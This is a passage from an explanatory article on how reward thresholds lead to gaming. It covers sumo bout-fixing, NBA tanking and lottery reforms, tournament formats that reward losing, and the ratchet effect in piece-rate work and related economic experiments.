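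Two former wrestlers had publicly named 29 men who they said fixed bouts and 14 who they said refused. When two of the 29 met and one was on the margin, his chance of winning was 26 percentage points higher than it otherwise would have been against the same man. In bouts that involved any of the 14, being on the margin gave no detectable advantage. Extra effort is therefore unlikely to explain the pattern, since it should have helped in those bouts too. When two wrestlers on neither list met, being on the margin gave an advantage of 18 points, so Duggan and Levitt conclude that most of these wrestlers probably fixed bouts as well.

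Other results do less to distinguish the two explanations. The advantage also disappeared when the opponent was in contention for a large tournament prize, but such an opponent would both refuse to sell the bout and try harder to win it. Wrestlers who meet often should find it easier to keep a deal going. The abstract of an earlier working paper by Duggan and Levitt reported that wrestlers on the margin won more often against frequent opponents, but the published article found no such effect.

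### Why the trainees fought honestly

Sumo results are public, so other researchers have been able to check the study. *Entangled vs. Separable Choice* (2024) rebuilt the data from a public archive, counting each bout once for each wrestler, and got 64,304 observations, compared with 64,272 in the original. Hori and Iwamoto reproduced the main results, then extended the analysis to July 2012 and to the lower divisions.

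Trainees in sumo's lower divisions fight seven bouts and need four wins for a winning record. The fourth win is worth much more in the ranking than any other, yet their results matched the coin-toss prediction almost exactly. Between 1989 and 2000, trainees who needed a fourth win in their last bout, against opponents who didn't, won no more often than usual. The margin of error was about eight percentage points, so a small advantage is possible, but not one of 25 points. If effort explained the results in the top divisions, it should have helped the trainees as well.

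Trainees had little opportunity to make a deal. Organisers usually pair trainees with the same record, so one with three wins and three losses normally faces another who needs the fourth win just as much. Trainees also have little money and are unlikely to meet the same opponent in the next tournament. The jump in the ranking therefore wasn't enough to produce fixing, because a wrestler also needed an opponent who valued the win less and a way to compensate him.

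### Fewer suspicious wins after 2000

For the later years, Hori and Iwamoto concentrated on wrestlers in the top two divisions below the elite ranks, because the eighth win matters most to them. All figures are in percentage points:

| Period | Extra wins on the margin, last day | Extra wins on the margin, last three days | Change in the next tournament, same opponent, after winning on the margin |
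|---|---|---|---|
| January 1989 to January 2000 | 27.2 | 18.3 | −14.5 |
| March 2000 to January 2011 | 10.9 | 7.7 | −3.0 |
| May 2011 to July 2012 | 6.8 | 3.2 | −3.1 |

In the second period, wrestlers on the margin still won more often than expected, but the apparent return of favours was small enough to be due to chance. Without other evidence, it would be hard to rule out that they won more because they tried harder.

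*Corruption in Professional Sumo* (Dietl, Lang and Werner, 2010) found that fixing declined after January 2000 and reappeared between 2003 and 2006. According to Wray Vamplew's summary on the website Playing Pasts, the suspicious pattern almost vanished while the Japan Sumo Association, the sport's governing body, had temporarily reduced the jump in reward at the eighth win. If so, this would be direct evidence that reducing the jump reduces fixing. But Hori and Iwamoto doubt that the eighth win lost much of its importance in those years. The decline also began just after the allegations of late 1999, so the wrestlers may have been afraid of getting caught.

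### What the police found on the phones

In early 2011, police investigating illegal betting on baseball found text messages about fixed bouts on wrestlers' phones. One wrestler reportedly described how he would attack and how he wanted his opponent to fall. According to CBS News' *Sumo Tripped Up By Bout-fixing Scandal*, the messages indicated a price of hundreds of thousands of yen (thousands of dollars) per bout. RNZ (2011) reported that three wrestlers admitted to fixing bouts and trading wins. Wrestlers therefore used both cash and returned favours.

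Many of the accused had repeatedly fought to avoid demotion from the second division, according to Sumo Fan Magazine's *Yaocho timeline* (2011). Wrestlers below that level receive no salary, so these men faced another sharp drop in reward. According to Duggan and Levitt, the wrestler ranked fortieth earned about $170,000 a year and the one ranked seventieth about $15,000.

The Association cancelled its next tournament, the first cancellation since 1946. It told 19 wrestlers and one stablemaster to retire, and suspended three other people for two years. According to Sumo Fan Magazine, these three were punished less severely because they confessed.

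The punishments also provided a check on the statistics, because the inquiry began with phone messages, not suspicious results. Hori and Iwamoto looked at the last three days of tournaments between 2000 and the scandal. In bouts where the Association later punished both wrestlers, the one on the margin had won about 20 percentage points more often than expected. Where it punished neither, the excess was 4.5 points, which could reflect effort or deals the inquiry missed. The difference makes it much more likely that fixing caused most of the larger excess in the 1990s.

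The Association claimed that fixing was an entirely new problem and that it had found no evidence against wrestlers in the highest ranks. Duggan and Levitt's results contradict the first claim. Hori and Iwamoto's follow-up, *Are yokozuna sacred?*, casts doubt on the second by finding statistical signs that even grand champions took part.

Hori and Iwamoto conclude that statistically detectable match-fixing almost disappeared after the scandal. Their data cover only eight tournaments, however, and the 3.2-point advantage in the table has a margin of error of nearly seven points either way. The true advantage was clearly smaller than in the 1990s, but it could have been as large as in the decade before the scandal. Wrestlers may also have learned to hide their deals better.

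Hori and Iwamoto warn that fixing could return as memories of the punishments fade, because the incentives remain. Duggan and Levitt point out that removing the jump in rewards at the eighth win would end the reason for fixing, but that the jump may also make spectators care about otherwise unimportant bouts. Pairing wrestlers who have seven wins with each other on the last day, much as organisers already do with trainees, might keep that interest and prevent them from trading wins that day, since both would need the eighth. They could still fix bouts a day or two earlier.

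## The NBA draft lottery and losing on purpose

A basketball team can gain from losing without making a deal with its opponent, unlike a sumo wrestler, who wants a payment or a favour for conceding a bout. In the National Basketball Association (NBA), the leading North American league, teams with poor records have usually had the best chance of signing the most promising new players.

The NBA has 30 teams in two conferences, and each team plays 82 games in the regular season. Sixteen teams then reach the playoffs, the knockout rounds that decide the championship. New players join through a yearly *draft*, in which teams take turns choosing them. *Axiomatic Characterizations of Draft Rules* (2022), a theoretical study, describes the draft's main goal as reducing competitive imbalance. If the most successful teams could also sign the best new players, weak teams might stay weak for years.

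The league can't measure a team's weakness directly, so it uses wins and losses. A team that can no longer reach the playoffs gains little from another win, while another loss may help it get a better player. Sports writers call losing on purpose for this reason *tanking*.

Managers and coaches can tank without asking any player to miss a shot. The Ringer (2025) mentions line-up changes during games, possibly embellished injuries to key players on losing teams, and a sudden interest in developing young players in March and April. This is hard to police because the NBA can't tell a coach whom to play or for how long.

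### Four decades of changing odds

Until 1984, the worst team in each conference tossed a coin for the first pick, and the other teams chose in reverse order of their records. After accusations that teams were losing on purpose, the NBA held its first lottery in 1985, with equal chances for every team that had missed the playoffs. According to Soebbing and Humphreys (2010), in *Do Gamblers Think That Teams Tank?*, some owners disliked this because they thought it did too little for the worst teams. The league then tilted the odds back towards those teams in two steps, and flattened them again in 2019:

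| Drafts | Worst team's chance of the first pick | Chance of the best team that missed the playoffs |
|---|---|---|
| Up to 1984 | 50%, if worst in its conference | 0% |
| 1985–1989 | Equal (one in seven in 1985) | Equal |
| 1990–1993 | 16.7% | 1.5% |
| 1994–2018 | 25% | 0.5% |
| 2019–2026 | 14% | 0.5% |

From 2019, the second- and third-worst teams also had a 14 per cent chance of getting the first pick. The lottery decided only the first four picks, and the remaining teams chose in reverse order of their records.

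### Losing under each set of rules

Taylor and Trogdon (2002) compared one season under each of the first three systems in *Losing to Win*. They tested whether teams lost more often after being eliminated from playoff contention, controlling for the quality of both teams and home advantage. Baylor University's *Are NBA Teams 'Losing to Win?'* gives their results. In 1983–84, eliminated teams were about two and a half times more likely to lose than playoff-bound teams. In 1984–85, when every non-playoff team had the same chance in the lottery, there was no statistically significant difference. In 1989–90, with weighted odds, eliminated teams were again more than twice as likely to lose.

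"Two and a half times more likely" is almost certainly a ratio of odds, which is what a logistic regression produces, because multiplying a 50 per cent chance of losing by 2.5 would give 125 per cent. With odds of 2.5 to 1, the team would lose an otherwise even game about 71 per cent of the time.

The middle season, 1984–85, makes the result more convincing. If teams played badly only because they were disappointed or tired once their season was effectively over, they should have done so that year too. But with one season per system, something else about those seasons could explain part of the difference.

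*Tournament Incentives, League Policy, and NBA Team Performance Revisited* (Price, Soebbing and colleagues, 2010) later used every game from 1977 to 2007 and allowed for lasting differences between teams and between seasons. It found more deliberate losing late in the season in the years when the reward for finishing last was largest. *Trust the Process*, a student thesis, applied a modified version of Taylor and Trogdon's regression to 2016–17 and 2017–18, when the worst team still had a 25 per cent chance of the first pick, and found similar results.

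Soebbing and Humphreys looked at betting on 7,339 games from 2003–04 to 2008–09. Bookmakers set a *point spread*, which works as a forecast of the winning margin. The spread moved by between one and four points when a team had reason to tank, so bettors apparently expected tanking. The evidence from the games themselves was mixed, perhaps partly because a true drop in performance of two points could easily go undetected. Final margins differed from the spread with a standard deviation of about 11 points, and only about 60 games a season had a home team that was already out of the running.

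The 2019 change seemed to work at first. In *On the Incentive Structure of Tournaments*, Schmidt (2024) found that teams competing for the top lottery odds used weaker line-ups in 2017–18 but not in 2018–19. He attributes the difference to the flatter odds. However, his comparison covers only two seasons, and teams' behaviour a few years later makes a lasting effect doubtful.

### The race to the bottom in 2025–26

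The 2026 draft had an unusually strong group of new players. In February, CBS Sports' *NBA Tank Watch* expected nine of the ten worst teams to lose on purpose for the rest of the season. According to an Associated Press report carried by WTOP, five teams (Washington, Indiana, Memphis, Brooklyn and Utah) won fewer than 18 per cent of their games after the All-Star break in February. No earlier season had so many teams losing that often after the break.

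The NBA fined Utah $500,000 that month. According to Deseret News (2026), Utah had benched two leading players who were able to play for the whole fourth quarter of two close games. CBS Sports' *NBA fines Jazz $500,000 and Pacers $100,000 over roster management* reports that Utah led one of these games by seven points when the quarter began and lost it by three. Utah still won the other game. The league also fined Indiana $100,000 for holding out three starters from a game against Utah, as The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Tankers beware* (2026) reports.

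The three worst teams all had a 14 per cent chance of the first pick, but a team still had a reason to finish last rather than third-last. The lottery decided only the first four picks, so the worst team could fall no further than fifth, while the third-worst could fall to seventh, as Sports Illustrated's *NBA Tank Tracker* points out.

Conditional trades added more thresholds. Indiana had traded its pick to the Los Angeles Clippers but would keep it if it landed in the top four or at tenth or later, according to FanSided's *Final NBA Draft Lottery odds* (2026). Finishing with one of the three worst records gave Indiana a 52.1 per cent chance of a top-four pick, while the fourth-worst record would have given it 48.1 per cent.

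New Orleans offers a rough comparison, because it had already traded its pick away and could gain nothing by losing. The calculation below uses the records of the ten worst teams on 4 March, from Sports Illustrated's *As NBA Looks to Solve Tanking, League's Worst Teams Post Remarkable Losing Streak*, and their final records, from Sports Illustrated's *NBA Draft Lottery Odds Are Official* (2026):

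| | Games won before 4 March | Games won from 4 March |
|---|---|---|
| New Orleans | 30% | 37% |
| The nine other teams | 31% | 22% |

Tanking would produce this difference, but New Orleans is one team and had 19 games left to play. Sacramento, which CBS Sports ranked first for tanking in February, improved more than New Orleans did and won 8 of its last 19 games.

### Thirty-seven balls

On 28 May 2026, the league's owners voted 29 to 1 for the *3-2-1 lottery*, a new system for the 2027 to 2029 drafts. Each of 16 teams gets between one and three balls, and the draw decides all 16 picks.

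The number of balls depends partly on the *play-in*, a short qualifying round for the last playoff places. In each conference, the seventh- and eighth-placed teams play one game, and the winner reaches the playoffs. The ninth- and tenth-placed teams play another, and the loser is eliminated. The loser of the first game then plays the winner of the second for the last playoff place. Ten teams in the league finish too low for the play-in.

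| Finish | Teams | Balls each | Total balls | Chance of the first pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three worst records | 3 | 2 | 6 | 2/37 = 5.4% |
| Other teams that miss the play-in | 7 | 3 | 21 | 3/37 = 8.1% |
| Ninth and tenth in each conference | 4 | 2 | 8 | 2/37 = 5.4% |
| Losers of the games between seventh and eighth | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1/37 = 2.7% |
| All | 16 | | 37 | 100% |

The three worst teams can't fall below the twelfth pick, while the others can fall to sixteenth.

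The value of one more loss depends on whether it changes a team's finishing place. The next table shows how much a one-place drop changes a team's chances, in percentage points. The new top-five figures use the baseline odds in FanSided's *NBA Draft Lottery odds today put Rockets in control* (2026), which leave out the limits on repeated high picks.

| One more loss moves the team from | First pick, old rules | First pick, new rules | Top-five pick, old rules | Top-five pick, new rules |
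|---|---|---|---|---|
| Second-worst to worst | 0 | 0 | +20 | 0 |
| Third-worst to second-worst | 0 | 0 | +13 | 0 |
| Fourth-worst to third-worst | +1.5 | −2.7 | +12 | −11 |
| Fifth-worst to fourth-worst | +2.0 | 0 | +11 | 0 |
| Any one place between tenth-worst and fifth-worst | +1.5 | 0 | +5 to +7 | 0 |
| The last play-in place to missing the play-in | +1.0 | +2.7 | +4 | +11 |

The old rules rewarded a team for almost every place it fell in the standings, most of all near the bottom. Under the new rules, a team that drops into the bottom three loses a lottery ball, so teams near that cutoff now have a reason to win. The order of teams from fourth-worst to tenth-worst no longer matters for the lottery.

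As with a sales quota, this threshold has little effect on a team that is far from it. Washington won 17 games in 2025–26 and would have needed six more to finish outside the bottom three.

The new rules also create a larger reward for losing at the edge of the play-in. A team that drops out of the play-in gains a lottery ball, and its chance of a top-five pick rises from 28 to 39 per cent. (The old-rules figures in that row assume that the team would have lost in the play-in.) But it gives up its chance of reaching the playoffs, which is one in four for a tenth-placed team if each game is a coin toss. Playoff games bring in a lot of money, so many teams would still prefer to enter the play-in, though a team with injured players or a strong draft ahead might not.

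Dropping from eighth to ninth also gives a team more lottery balls, but on the same assumption it cuts the team's chance of reaching the playoffs from 75 to 25 per cent. A team that finishes ninth or tenth has no lottery reason to lose in the play-in, because it keeps its two balls even if it qualifies for the playoffs.

Besides setting the lottery odds, the league can now fine a team up to $10 million for tanking or take away lottery balls or draft picks, according to NBC Sports' *NBA owners overwhelmingly approve new '3-2-1' lottery reform/anti-tanking proposal* (2026). No team can have the first pick in two consecutive years or a top-five pick in three consecutive years. These limits still apply to a pick after a team trades it. Memphis, which cast the only vote against the plan, had traded for a possible claim on Utah's 2027 pick. Under the top-five limit, that pick can be no higher than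 sixth.

NBC Sports mainly objects that the draft now does less for the teams it was meant to help. A weak team that is trying its best can finish last and still pick twelfth several years in a row.

### The first weeks of 2026–27

The early results suggest that the league still has bad teams. Two weeks into the season, five teams had won only one game each, according to CBS Sports' *NBA relegation zone predictions* (2026). FanSided reported that Utah had 1 win and 11 losses by 12 November.

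We can learn almost nothing about tanking from these records, since it is most common late in the season. Utah can't have a top-five pick in 2027, and its own pick will go to Memphis if that pick is better than Minnesota's and Cleveland's. Utah therefore has little reason to lose, and CBS Sports describes it as trying to win and failing. Several other weak teams have also traded away their picks or the right to the better of two picks.

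Even a clear fall in late-season losing next spring would be hard to interpret. NBC Sports expected less tanking in 2026–27 under any rules, because the 2027 draft looks much weaker than the last one. The league's new powers to punish teams could also deter tanking, whatever the lottery odds.

*From Metrics to Decisions in NBA Analytics* (2026) proposes a more careful test. Researchers would first calculate how much one more loss on a given date changes the expected value of a team's pick, then check whether the team's behaviour changes accordingly. They would also run the test at boundaries where the lottery rule doesn't change, much as Kuhn and Yu did with invented sales thresholds.

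### Other ways to order the draft

Before the vote, the NBA also considered freezing the odds on a fixed date or basing them on two years of results, according to Sports Illustrated. Freezing the odds would remove the reason to lose after that date but not before it.

The women's league, the WNBA, now uses teams' records over two years in its draft lottery. Each loss counts for less in any one draft but counts in two drafts, so the total reward for losing may hardly change. Hill's *Tournament incentives and performance*, a study of the WNBA's 2000–2019 seasons, found that teams were more likely to lose once they were out of playoff contention, mostly in the seasons after a 2015 lottery change meant to reduce tanking.

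The Gold Plan, which Adam Gold proposed in 2010 and the Professional Women's Hockey League uses, bases draft order on wins instead of losses. A team's wins start to count once it can no longer reach the playoffs, and the team with the most of these wins picks first. Weak teams drop out of the playoff race earlier, so they have more games in which to collect wins. But until then a team still benefits from losing, because the sooner it drops out, the more of its games will count.

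Benesh (2026), in *Reducing the Incentive to Tank*, tries to weaken this incentive by making the date uncertain. His version works like this:

1. At the end of the season, the league looks up how many games the sixth-placed team in each conference lost. (Sixth is the last place that guarantees a spot in the playoffs.)
2. For every other team in the conference that is in the lottery, the counting date is the day when it lost one game more than that.
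3. The team's score is the number of games it won after that date.

In 2023–24, New Orleans finished sixth in the Western Conference with 33 losses. Portland's 34th loss came on 2 February, when it had 15 wins. It finished with 21 wins, six more than it had on that date, so its score was 6. If New Orleans had won its last game of the season, in April, Portland's date would have been 28 January instead. So when Portland played on 29 January, nobody could know whether a win or a loss would help it in the draft.

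The uncertainty covers only part of the season. The sixth-placed team has lost between 28 and 41 games in every full season since 2000, so a team with fewer than 28 losses can be fairly confident that losing will still bring its date closer, and a team with 42 or more should try to win.

Benesh accepts that his plan makes it harder for truly bad teams to get high picks. In 2024–25, Toronto would have come first in his ranking although six teams had worse records. Philadelphia, which many people suspected of tanking, would have dropped from fifth to fourteenth. Those teams were playing under the old rules, so the ranking can't show how they would have played under his.

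Benesh reports that Banchio and Munro have proved that any draft system with unequal chances that depends only on final results gives teams some reason to underperform. The play-in cliff in the 3-2-1 lottery is one example of such an incentive. Banchio and Munro propose tracking each team's results during the season and ceasing to adjust its draft chances at a date that depends on those results. Benesh objects that such a system may be hard to run or explain.

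Equal odds for every team, as in 1985, would also avoid the problem, but would give the weakest team no more help than one that narrowly missed the playoffs.

### Losing in order to advance

Sports organisers can accidentally reward a loss even when they aren't trying to help weak teams. Suppose the top two teams in a football league and the winner of a cup qualify for a European competition. If the cup winner is already in the top two, its cup place passes to the losing finalist.

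Rovers lost the cup final to United and are in the middle of the league table. On the last day of the season they play United, who are third and will finish second if they win. If Rovers win, United qualify through the cup and Rovers get nothing. If Rovers lose, United qualify through the league and Rovers inherit the cup place.

*Misaligned incentives in sports* (2024) summarises a general result about such systems that Dagaev and Sonin proved in 2018. When the same teams compete for places in a *round-robin* tournament, where every team plays every other, and in one or more knockout tournaments, a team can benefit from losing unless vacant places always go to the next team in the round-robin. A team can also benefit from losing when two or more round-robin tournaments each award places.

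The qualification rules for the Europa League, Europe's second-tier club competition, had this flaw until the 2014–15 season. *The incentive (in)compatibility of group-based qualification systems* (2018) reports the same flaw in qualification for the Champions League, the top competition, in three seasons between 2016 and 2019. In the example, giving the vacant place to the third-placed team in the league would remove Rovers' reason to lose.

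A loss can also bring an easier opponent. Many tournaments begin with groups in which the top two teams advance. If a strong team unexpectedly comes second in its group, a team in another group may prefer to finish second rather than first to avoid playing it. Pauly's *Can Strategizing in Round-Robin Subtournaments Be Avoided?* (2014) proves that, under several reasonable conditions, no format of this kind can rule out deliberate losing.

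Two pairs tried to lose the same match in the women's badminton doubles at the 2012 London Olympics. Tian Qing and Zhao Yunlei of China, who were among the favourites, had lost a match and come second in their group, which put them in the same half of the draw as the winners of another group. A Chinese pair and a South Korean pair, both already qualified, then played each other to decide who would win that other group. Both pairs served into the net and hit shots wide.

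The top-seeded Chinese pair managed to lose and came second. They would next play the winner of a third group, so a South Korean pair and an Indonesian pair then both tried to lose the match that would decide that group. The Badminton World Federation disqualified all four pairs, and Tian and Zhao won the gold medal.

For the 2016 Olympics, the federation introduced a second draw for the pairs that came second in their groups, so that they couldn't choose their next opponents by losing. *Mitigating the risk of tanking in multi-stage tournaments* (2022) describes another remedy, in which the teams that did best in the groups choose their own opponents. A team could then avoid a strong rival by winning its group, instead of losing on purpose.

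## Piece rates in a machine shop and hidden ability

Like athletes who lose on purpose to get an easier opponent or a better draft pick, workers on piece rates may hold back because they fear that high output now will bring a lower rate or a higher target later. This is called the ratchet effect, and it is hard to detect because the employer doesn't know how much the workers could produce.

The sociologist Donald Roy spent eleven months in 1944 and 1945 operating a drill in an American machine shop, without telling the managers or the other workers that he was doing research. His article, *Quota Restriction and Goldbricking in a Machine Shop*, appeared in 1952 and later in French as *Deux formes de freinage dans un atelier de mécanique* (Roy, 2000).

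The company set a price for each kind of piece and credited operators with the pieces they turned in, but it paid at least 85 cents an hour. An operator whose pieces came to 50 cents an hour earned 85 cents, and so did one whose pieces came to 80 cents. Pay rose with output only above 85 cents, so the guarantee changed the slope of pay at that point without creating a jump.

The operators also had an unofficial earnings ceiling of about $1.25 an hour, or $10 for an eight-hour day. Roy calls it a quota, but it was a maximum that the workers set for one another, unlike a sales quota.

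### Two clusters of earnings

Roy recorded 1,351 hours of piecework over ten months:

| Value of pieces turned in, per hour | Hours | Share of hours |
|---|---|---|
| Exact value unknown, but below 85 cents | 103.9 | 7.7% |
| 5 to 34 cents | 103.8 | 7.7% |
| 35 to 54 cents | 294.6 | 21.8% |
| 55 to 84 cents | 179.2 | 13.3% |
| 85 cents to $1.14 | 88.6 | 6.6% |
| $1.15 to $1.24 | 83.0 | 6.1% |
| $1.25 to $1.34 | 496.3 | 36.7% |
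| $1.35 to $1.64 | 0 | 0% |
| $1.65 to $1.74 | 1.5 | 0.1% |

Roy's piecework hours fell into two clusters by earnings, one at the ceiling and another far below the guarantee. If he had worked equally hard on every job, and the prices had varied around a fair average, most hours should have fallen in the middle. Inexperience doesn't explain the two clusters. Roy reached 85 cents in 28 per cent of his piecework hours from November to February and in 66 per cent from March to August, but both periods had two clusters, and the upper one stayed in the same place.

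These figures are for one man, Roy. He judged himself about average among the drill operators, and his diary describes others who worked the same way.

### Why the operators stopped at $1.25

When Roy arrived, he told an experienced operator, Jack Starkey, that he hoped to average $1.25 an hour. Starkey replied angrily that $1.25 was the most anyone could safely turn in. If he turned in $1.50, he said, the department that set the prices would re-time the job the next day and halve the price. He told Roy about two men who had competed to turn in more. After they reached $1.65 an hour, the company halved their price.

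The operators therefore finished early or slowed down on well-paid jobs, which they called gravy. They also saved finished pieces to turn in on another day, much as salespeople move orders between quarters. One man told Roy that he had finished ten hours' work in four and passed the time for the rest of the night.

Roy tested how fast he could work on 20 jobs that allowed more than $1.30 an hour. He estimated that he could have earned $2.01 an hour on average, so the ceiling wasted 36 per cent of the time on these jobs. He thought this estimate was low, because practice would have made him faster. But it rests partly on short bursts of work. On one job he reached $2.55 in an hour's test but averaged $2.04 an hour over a full day. His record of idle time is more reliable. From March to August he lost 1.4 hours per eight-hour day on jobs where he kept to the ceiling, and in July and August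 he lost about two.

The operators said they feared a cut in their piece rates, but Roy pointed out that only an experiment that reduced this fear could show whether it was why they held back. Elton Mayo's research team had earlier blamed similar behaviour at Western Electric on workers' failure to understand management's economic reasoning, but the men in Roy's shop seemed to understand their pay very well.

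### Idling on a bad job

The lower cluster came from jobs with poor prices, which the operators called stinkers. Suppose a man is guaranteed 85 cents an hour even if he idles, and will work hard only if it brings him at least 15 cents more. On a job that could yield 95 cents, hard work adds only 10 cents, so he idles. On a job that could yield $1.05, it adds 20 cents, so he works. A moderate effort worth 70 cents would gain him nothing, because he would still be paid 85. Operators told Roy that their own dividing line was about $1.00.

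Sometimes the men worked even more slowly to get a better price. For at least nine months, those on Starkey's machine made only two or three hinge bases an hour, and the price rose from 23 cents to 28 and then to 31. They were holding out for 35 when one of them, Al McCann, got bored and ran the machine faster. He had claimed a piece took 16 minutes, but soon he was finishing a full day's quota in six hours, or about 11 minutes a piece.

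Operators had the clearest reason to hide their ability on new jobs, because the company timed their work to set the price per piece. While the company was timing one job, Roy followed his colleagues' advice to go slowly and made 64 pieces in a day. The next day, with the price fixed, he made 150 in seven and a half hours. He had expected 100 to take all his effort, so he too had underestimated how much he was holding back.

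### An able worker and a less able one

A two-year example shows when hiding ability pays. Frank is able and Walter is less so. Each can make one or two batches of parts a year, and the table gives the effort this takes, measured in dollars:

| | Frank | Walter |
|---|---|---|
| First batch | 20 | 60 |
| Second batch | 60 | 90 |
| Both batches | 80 | 150 |

A batch is worth 80 to the employer. The employer knows these figures but not which worker is which. A quarter of workers are like Frank. If the employer could tell the workers apart, it would ask Frank for two batches and pay him 80, just enough to cover his effort. It would ask Walter for one batch and pay him 60.

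If there were only one year, the employer could offer 60 for one batch or 120 for two. Walter would make one. Frank would gain 40 either way, so a dollar more for two batches would persuade him to make two. He gets more than his effort requires because he could always make one batch, as Walter does, and hide his ability.

With a second year to come, the employer can use what it learned in the first to set new terms. Frank then faces this choice:

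| Frank's output in year 1 | Gain in year 1 | Gain in year 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two batches for 120 | 40 | 0 (the employer now offers 80 for two) | 40 |
| One batch for 60 | 40 | 40 (the employer still can't recognise him) | 80 |

Frank does best by imitating Walter. Nobody makes the second batch in year 1, although it would have been worth 80 and required only 60 in effort.

The employer could try paying Frank to reveal his ability. Revealing it would lose Frank 40 next year, so he needs 160 for two batches this year instead of 120. But at that price Walter would also make two batches, gain 10, and leave before the employer offered him 80 for the same work. Paying more for a single batch doesn't help, because it makes imitating Walter more attractive to Frank. No pair of prices can separate them, because Frank needs an extra 100 for the second batch and Walter will make it for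 an extra 90.

This depends on how much Frank cares about the future. If a dollar next year were worth less than 75 cents to him now, he would need less than 90 extra, and the employer could tell the two apart.

### A promise has to be believed

If the employer instead promises to pay 120 for two batches in both years, and Frank believes the promise, he no longer loses anything by showing his ability, and the same extra dollar is enough to persuade him to make two. Walter still prefers to make one batch.

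But once Frank has made two batches, the employer can save 40 by breaking its promise and offering him 80. If Frank thinks the employer will keep its word with probability *q*, the pay he needs for two batches in year 1 is

160 − 40*q*

With full trust this is 120. It rises as trust falls, and above 150 Walter joins in. The promise can therefore separate the two workers only if Frank believes there is at least a one-in-four chance that the employer will keep it. An enforceable contract could make the promise credible, and so could the employer's reputation, if damaging it would lose the employer more than 40.

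Employers can also get round a promise without openly breaking it. Cardella and Depew (2016), in *Testing for the Ratchet Effect*, mention that a firm can give the job to new workers at a lower rate, move existing workers to different jobs or reclassify the work. Roy's colleagues similarly believed the company could change the size of a drill or the arrangement of a machine, call the work a new job and set a new price.

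### Targets that follow last year's output

Economists also studied the ratchet effect in centrally planned economies, where a factory that beat its plan could expect a harder one the next year. Martin Weitzman's *The "Ratchet Principle" and Performance Incentives* (1980) works out how much this weakens a bonus. The manager receives *b* for each unit above the target, and the planner then raises the next target by a fraction λ of the excess. If the manager discounts future money at an interest rate *r* and expects to stay indefinitely, one more unit today is worth

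*b* × *r*/(*r* + λ)

For example, suppose the bonus is $1 a unit, λ is a half and the interest rate is 10 per cent. An extra unit earns the manager $1 now, but it raises next year's target by half a unit, the following year's by a quarter, and so on. Those higher targets cost the manager 83 cents in present value, so the net incentive is only 17 cents. The planner could restore the incentive to $1 by paying a bonus of $6 a unit. A manager who expected to leave next year would keep the full $1, since somebody else would inherit the higher targets.

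Weitzman takes the planner's rule as given. In *Planning under Incomplete Information and the Ratchet Effect* (1985), Freixas, Guesnerie and Tirole instead let the planner use what it has learned to choose a new linear scheme each period. The target then rises because raising it is the planner's best response. The able firm may reveal its ability, hide it, or choose at random between the two.

*The Dynamics of Incentive Contracts* (Laffont and Tirole, 1988) allows any form of contract and a continuous range of abilities. It proves that without commitment, no first-period contract can make every agent reveal its ability. The reason is similar to the one in the example. A payment large enough to make an able agent reveal its ability may also attract a less able one, who takes the money and leaves. Some agents of different ability therefore produce the same amount, which economists call *pooling*.

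### Stuffing envelopes for 20 cents

In a workplace, researchers can't easily tell a worker who is holding back from one who is doing his best. In *Output restriction and the ratchet effect*, Cardella and Depew (2018) avoided this problem by first measuring what people could do when they had no reason to hide it. They asked participants at Texas Tech University to stuff real fundraising letters into envelopes for two ten-minute periods, and paid 20 cents a letter in the first.

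Some participants received 20 cents in the second period too, whatever they did in the first. Others knew that the rate could fall to 10 cents. In the individual version, it fell for anyone who had completed more than 29 letters. In the group version, it fell for all seven people in a session if at least four of them had done so. Some of these groups had three minutes to talk in private before they started.

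| Rule for the second-period rate | Participants | Average letters, first period | Share completing 29 or fewer | Share completing exactly 28 or 29 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always 20 cents | 42 | 34.6 | 24% | 2% |
| Individual output | 45 | 29.4 | 71% | 36% |
| Group output | 42 | 33.5 | 29% | 10% |
| Group output, after talking | 49 | 31.7 | 53% | 37% |

A worker who can complete 34 letters in the first period and 44 in the second is close to the median under the fixed rate. Under the individual rule, this worker earns $11.20 by working at full speed throughout, but $14.60 by stopping at 29 letters in the first period.

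Under the group rule, stopping at 29 always costs the same worker $1, but it preserves the higher rate, worth $4.40, only if exactly three of the other six go over the line. If the others behave as people did under the fixed rate, the chance of this is about 12 per cent, so holding back brings in about 53 cents on average, less than the $1 it costs. Each worker therefore does better to work at full speed and hope that others hold back.

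Talking didn't change these incentives, and nobody could see afterwards who had kept an agreement, but many more people stopped just at the line after talking. The evidence for this increase is strong. The fall in average output after talking is less certain, because it was small and there were only seven sessions.

Roy's fellow operators were in a similar position, since a price cut would affect everyone who did the job. They also had far longer than three minutes to talk. Joe Mucha, who used Roy's machine on the day shift, watched his output and warned him not to exceed the ceiling.

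The experiment made the threat unusually clear by announcing both the output threshold and the rate cut. It shows that people hold back when they are sure of the consequences, but not how well they guess an employer's intentions. Cardella and Depew also found that people who had held back were less productive in the second period, probably because they had practised less.

### When workers can go elsewhere

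*Competition and the Ratchet Effect* (Charness, Kuhn and Villeval, 2011) tested whether competition changes the result. In the experiment, workers of high or low ability chose high or low output, and firms then in effect chose whether to charge them a high or low fee for the job. Without competition, a substantial number of high-ability workers chose low output in the first period to avoid the high fee in the second. When firms competed for workers, or workers for jobs, this ratchet effect almost disappeared.

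The earlier example suggests why. If a rival employer could see that Frank had made two batches, it would gain by offering him more than 80 the next year. Since his two batches are worth 160, bidding between employers could push his pay well above the 120 he was afraid of losing, and he would want everyone to know how able he was. If there were more workers than jobs, hiding his ability would be risky because the employer might keep somebody who had produced more.

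Competition can protect Frank only if other employers can see what he produced and he is free to move. Roy's colleagues had less of this protection. In their introduction to the French translation, Briand and Chapoulie note that workers couldn't easily leave their jobs during the war.

Other experiments have given mixed results. According to Cardella and Depew, a 1998 experiment by Chaudhuri found little sign of the ratchet effect, but the participants who played employers rarely raised their demands after high output, so workers risked little by producing more. In 1999, Cooper and colleagues ran an experiment with Chinese students and managers, based on central planning, and found that productive firms did hold back to avoid harder targets.

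### Tree planters, teachers and managers

The most direct field test that Cardella and Depew describe took place at a tree-planting firm. Bellemare and Shearer told workers that they might later receive a higher piece rate if their productivity in a trial period was low enough. The workers planted less during the trial than in a comparison period. This is good evidence that real employees will hide ability to get better terms, although the offer made the reward for low output more obvious than it usually is.

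Evidence from ordinary targets is less direct. Macartney studied teachers who could earn bonuses when their pupils' results exceeded a target, and found falls in performance that fit the ratchet effect. Allen and Lueck found little sign of the effect in contracts between landowners and tenant farmers. Cardella and Depew suggest that the effect may not matter much in modern farming, or that the data could not reveal it.

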